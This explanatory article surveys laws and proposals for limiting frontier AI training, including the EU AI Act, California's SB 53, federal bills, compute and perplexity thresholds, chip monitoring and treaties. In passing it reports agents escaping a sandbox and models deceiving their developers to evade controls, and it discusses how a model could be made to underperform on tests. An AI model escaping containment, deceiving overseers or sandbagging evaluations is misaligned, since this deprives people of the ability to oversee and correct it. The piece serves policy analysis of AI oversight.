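No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a company to get permission before training a frontier model. Developers must keep records, assess risks and report some accidents, and a few of these duties apply before release. Proposals for stricter limits range from a risk assessment at the start of each training run to a worldwide halt. Some would be much easier to enforce than others.

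### The European Union's research exclusions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. A university's protein model can therefore stay exempt permanently, while a commercial model is exempt only until its launch.

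The research exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so a developer that deliberately tried out an agent on the public would lose it. It is less clear whether a developer would lose the exemption if its agents escaped from a sandbox, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, because the developer meant the test to stay in a simulated environment. Other laws, including those against hacking, still apply to exempt research.

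The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply during development. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before the run ends. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise during development, protect the model's weights and report serious incidents. Under the Commission's guidance, a model's life begins with its main pretraining run.

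But all these duties depend on the company eventually putting the model on the EU market. They may never apply to a research model it keeps to itself, unless that model comes from the same pretraining run as one already on that market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but it has no explicit power to stop a training run.

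### State laws on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses companies' internal use of AI models. It applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

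The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Loss of control or theft of model weights counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could qualify only under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and then only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents and have an arguable case for not reporting it.

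Companies also write the plans that the state judges them by. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one document to satisfy the law and use another "for real".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). The final text is closer to California's law and relies on published plans and reports, including on internal use, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits, which give someone other than the developer a reason to check whether the developer follows its plan.

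All three laws are milder than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, that bill would have required developers to include a way to shut a model down completely and made them liable for critical harms. Legislators responded to the veto by focusing on transparency.

### Federal policy before and after the November elections

The Trump administration has put more effort into limiting state laws than into replacing them. In December 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding some grants from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But only Congress or a court can override a state law. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that the Justice Department had set up its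 litigation team on schedule, but several other parts of the order had stalled.

In May 2026, the White House considered requiring government clearance before certain frontier models could be released. Trump's economic adviser compared this clearance to drug approval. The order that followed left testing voluntary. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei argues that the order should have required tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research.

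The government then halted two models without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic suspended access to them on June 12 because of export controls and restored it on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to do this, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). In July he backed a bill that would create a formal procedure for responding to AI incidents, with measures from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown.

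On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei (2026) welcomes the accord in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* because it advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. However, the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Congress has come closest to regulating research in two bills by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 4 draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. California's rules on internal risk would have been vulnerable because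 they concern what developers do internally.

In exchange, large developers would have faced a licensed audit every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Both the audits and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years. Labour unions and consumer groups objected to the freeze, and leading House Democrats on AI said the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue.

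The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, narrowed the restriction on states. It also set heavier duties for larger companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The strictest tier covers developers with over $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* reports that each of these developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety plan keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company uses the model internally. This would be a real review of internal deployment because an outsider would judge the plan itself as well as the company's compliance with it.

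In October, Anthropic circulated its own bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and that no other agency could suspend a model's development or internal use. A training run would seldom meet the imminent-risk test at the start, because nobody could yet show that the harm was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

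The elections of November 3 changed the prospects for all these bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) report that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

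None of this is law, and bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump can veto any that Congress passes. Even the new majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. A federal ban on state regulation of AI development now looks unlikely, but so does a strict federal limit without Republican support.

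### What would trigger a stricter limit?

Any limit needs a trigger, a fact that brings it into effect. The proposals differ most in whether an outsider could check that fact.

| Trigger | What an inspector could observe | How a developer could evade it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training or internal use | The date, the budget and the risk assessment | Describing a new model as an update | An agency, with licensed evaluators |
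| Using a new model for AI research | Access permissions and usage records | Describing capability research as safety work | An agency |
| A capability score | Results on a secret test | Making the model do worse on the test, or improving it in ways the test misses | Developers, or an agency |
| Amount of training compute | Chips, electricity and computer logs | Hiding chips, splitting a run or using better methods | Legislators |
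| Hazardous biological data | Who holds the data and who requests it | Using old copies or making new data | Funders and data custodians |
| Chips that can only run finished models | Chip designs and factory output | Training on older chips | Countries that make advanced chips |
| A treaty | Declared data centres and chip sales | Secret sites and small-scale research | Member governments |

### Amodei's five principles

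Amodei's outline for a federal law would apply only to frontier developers. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, describes its five principles:

1. Developers would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training it or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Agencies or licensed testers would check for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use.
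3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work.
5. Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

A law could easily require a risk assessment before training, but ensuring that the assessment was any good would be much harder. Mowshowitz supports the requirement but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. A developer could also avoid the requirement by continuing to train an old model and calling the result an update. A law could close that loophole by counting all the computing power used on a model since its first pretraining run.

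Whether a developer observes the waiting period depends on how it uses the new model internally. An inspector could check whether the developer's software blocks the model from capability projects, which is better evidence than a promise from staff. But "safety work" and "much more capable" would need as much interpretation as the terms of Anthropic's own 14-day wait. Evaluators would therefore have to see research plans as well as access records, and companies guard those plans closely. Diario TI reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's November findings from the public for commercial reasons.

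For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, and suggests that a qualified agency such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could set them. He does not say what the thresholds should be. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down isn't enough. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would still need a threshold, since inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden system before it was finished.

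### OpenAI's perplexity limits

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested more specifically that developers agree on limits that depend partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, testers have the model read a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and give each possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the model's loss on it is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows as *p* falls. The average loss over the passage is called the log-perplexity, and the perplexity is *e* raised to that power.

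If the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token passage, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

OpenAI has published its own scores, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports most of them. The middle column below converts each score into a typical probability for the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

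| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities, not yet known |

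Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. This unpredictability is a reason to pause and examine models at fixed intervals, but it also means nobody can say why a limit of 0.70 would be safer than one of 0.72.

An inspector could measure perplexity with fairly little computation by running the model on text it has never seen. OpenAI measured it on its own private code, so other companies can't repeat the measurement. A regulator would need a secret collection of text that no developer had used in training. It would also have to correct for the way each model divides text into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and another into 200, the same total loss gives the second model half the average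 loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the passage would solve that problem.

Evasion is harder to prevent. OpenAI acknowledged in its post that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use its remaining chips for reinforcement learning. It could also leave out training data that resembled the test to make the model look weaker than it was. OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

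The score can't show how a model compares with a person either, although OpenAI wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". In a 2022 study by Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues, people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models, so a limit relative to people would have to use other tests.

The proposal also leaves open who would enforce it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal does not specify what safety milestone developers would have to reach, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Without a test that a successor could fail, developers under commercial pressure would probably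 decide that they had met the milestone.

### Why a training run is easier to detect than a new method

One advantage of limiting computing power is that large training runs are physically conspicuous. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training data. Training a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations, California's threshold.

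A top AI chip from 2023 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. To finish the run in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 of these chips, which would use around 45 megawatts of electricity, including cooling, or as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. Newer chips are more efficient, but frontier runs have also grown. Inspectors could look for such a site through chip sales, electricity contracts, building permits and satellite images, or hear about it from one of its many workers.

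A better algorithm may be only a few lines of code. A researcher can test it on a small model and carry it in their head to another company, and the data centre looks no different afterwards. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could use about 1.25 × 10^25 operations to get the abilities that once took 10^26, so a limit fixed at 10^26 would no longer stop it.

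Legislators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring in more companies and university laboratories. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make changes to its threshold especially slow. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it. An agency could change the limit faster, but it would also have more power to expand its own authority.

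Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is used for, since the same chips can train a new model or serve customers of an old one. Reinforcement learning makes the two uses even harder to tell apart, because much of the computing goes into running the model on tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers comply with limits on training. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a log of each training run. Inspectors could then take a random sample of chips and rerun parts of the logged training to see whether the records matched. If a company with 100,000 chips secretly used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 1,000. Inspectors could catch a large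 secret run without examining most of the chips or reading the company's research plans.

But they can only sample chips they know about. In November, the Commerce Department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The department also issued a rule that month to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries, as Lau and colleagues report. Congress may soon tighten chip export rules further through the annual defence bill. These measures aim to limit China's access to chips, but a register of chip locations would also make it easier to check limits on training. Millions of chips are already in use, so a register that included only new ones would take years to become useful.

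### Controls on biological data

Some researchers would restrict the data instead of the computing power. A model needs data to learn to design dangerous viruses, and the most useful data often come from slow, expensive laboratory work, such as measuring how mutations change a virus's ability to infect human cells. Biosecurity researchers have proposed grading biological data by risk, much as biosafety levels grade organisms. Most data would remain open, but scientists could use the most hazardous data only on secure computers.

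Funders and the institutions that hold the data could enforce this proposal without inspecting AI companies, because they could see who asked for access and why. The NIH could make it a condition of grants for new experiments, so it is unusually clear how the proposal could be added to existing rules.

The controls would come too late for data that are already public, since anyone may have a copy. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, but other researchers restored some of the missing ability by training the published model on such data. Controls would work best for data that nobody has collected yet. They would also leave most AI research unrestricted, which is an advantage if the worry is engineered pandemics but a serious gap if it is loss of control.

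### A hardwired pause

A "hardwired pause" would use chips that can run finished models but can't train new ones. To train a model, a chip has to work out how each weight contributed to an error, change the weights, and exchange the results with thousands of other chips, whereas running a finished model only requires applying the weights. A manufacturer could build one model's weights permanently into the circuits, so that the chip couldn't train another. People would keep the benefits of existing AI while research on larger models slowed down.

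Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could check the designs there. The governments that host those factories would have most of the control, and they would need to agree among themselves.

The main weakness is that older chips could still train models for years, so a government that wanted a quick pause would have to buy them back or monitor them. A chip that could load different models would also be much less secure than one with fixed weights, because a developer could use it for the attempts that make up most of reinforcement learning and use fewer ordinary chips for the rest of the training. But customers would object to fixed weights because they couldn't repair a flaw without replacing the chip. Even a perfect inference-only chip could run thousands of agents doing AI research, so some recursive self-improvement would still be possible during a pause.

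### A halt by treaty

A treaty could combine several of these limits. Its members might ban training above a certain size, register large collections of chips, allow inspections and restrict research into more efficient training. They could introduce the terms in stages, starting by exchanging information, and lift the ban when they agreed that developers could build stronger systems safely.

Inspectors could check the hardware terms about as well as they could check a national limit. The research restrictions would be far harder to verify, because a small team could break them with ordinary computers. Members might have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence services, with the register of chips as a backup. Supporters accept that a treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and that inspections could leak secrets or give authoritarian governments new powers.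 They think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would be worse.

A country can make some rules without waiting for others. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as influencing when AI above a given level of capability appears in a jurisdiction. In the group's scenario for a slowdown, international coordination came before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation. Domestic rules would also give governments practice in inspecting data centres before they had to inspect a rival's.

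### Who would control the regulator?

Many critics fear regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to control the rules. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that Amodei's outside auditors would come from a network of organisations with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. The AI safety field is small, so conflicts of interest are a reasonable concern whatever Amodei's motives. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

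The shortage of qualified evaluators could also shut out competitors. In its newsletter article, amuse imagines a system in which only three firms can inspect and every appointment takes nine months. A large company could wait that long, but a new one might run out of money. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by applying its strictest tier only to very large developers and having Congress's audit office examine the market for assessors every year. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. Developers would then not pay for the reviews, but the government would have to hire scarce experts.

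Capture can also make rules too weak, which may be the greater danger when companies write the bills. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's October draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. After the November essay, he argued that the company's lobbying aims for minimal oversight despite what Amodei writes. In the essay, Amodei says federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can exceed, but the October draft would have overridden some state laws. Legislators can test the company's position by asking it to support a bill as strong as the essay's proposals.

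Others worry more about the government. Le Pogam, the start-up founder who criticised Amodei's essay, complains in Freedom Bunker that the essay discusses aligning AI at length but not aligning the officials who could switch it off. Events in 2026 partly support this concern. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. The hacking risk may have justified the suspension, but a power to halt training would let any administration punish a company it disliked or help one it preferred.

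The usual protections are published criteria, a time limit on each order and quick court review. Amodei would require any block to follow a defined administrative process, and the FRONTIER Act would allow limited judicial review of emergency orders. The June suspension is also an argument for a new law, because officials improvised with a power Congress designed for exports.

Protections against overreach can keep officials from acting in time. A rule that applies only to imminent catastrophes prevents them from interfering with ordinary research, but also from requiring a cheap repair months earlier. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. One solution is to match an agency's power to the evidence. The agency could require better monitoring on its own authority when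 it found a defect, but would need a judge's approval to stop a training run for more than a few weeks.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, prosecutors or customers could argue that the agreement restricted competition, and customers who won could collect three times their losses. A safety motive might not protect the companies. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that this kind of argument could not justify restricting competition.

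This makes OpenAI's plan for common limits riskier than it looks if companies adopt it among themselves, because a court could see it as an agreement not to compete on speed. They can more safely lobby together for a law, share information about accidents and develop common tests, as long as each company decides for itself when to train and release its models.

Congress or the president could remove much of the remaining antitrust risk. If a statute required companies to delay a model, complying with it would not be a conspiracy between rivals. Congress could also narrowly exempt safety agreements that a public agency has approved. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19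 pandemic. Any exemption should exclude agreements on prices, customers and wages, because these would not improve safety.

### The cost of limits

Limits could also delay useful medicines, software and scientific discoveries. A rule based on compute or perplexity would delay harmless and dangerous models alike, because neither measure shows what a model will be used for. Companies also complain about the cost of complying with different state laws. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that a "patchwork" of state laws could disrupt innovation when global competition is intense, in a discussion reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). A federal floor would leave some of that patchwork in place. The compliance cost is easier to justify for the frontier laws than for AI regulation in general, since the frontier laws mainly affect a few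 very large companies and already resemble one another.

A fixed compute ceiling would be especially restrictive, because a developer that hit it would have to stop until the law changed. Capability thresholds are less rigid, because the developer can continue once it has shown that its safeguards are adequate. But capabilities are also the hardest to measure. A regulator could therefore use computing power to decide which training runs to examine, and use tests and the developer's safety evidence to decide which to stop.

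Some policies would be worth having even if fears about the pace of AI proved exaggerated. Fist, Khan and colleagues considered whether governments should deliberately slow AI down, and then offered *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list of measures they expect few people to regret. Incident reports, a register of large data centres and more government experts would fit that description. Each is fairly cheap and does not delay training runs, and a government would need all three before it could enforce a stricter limit.
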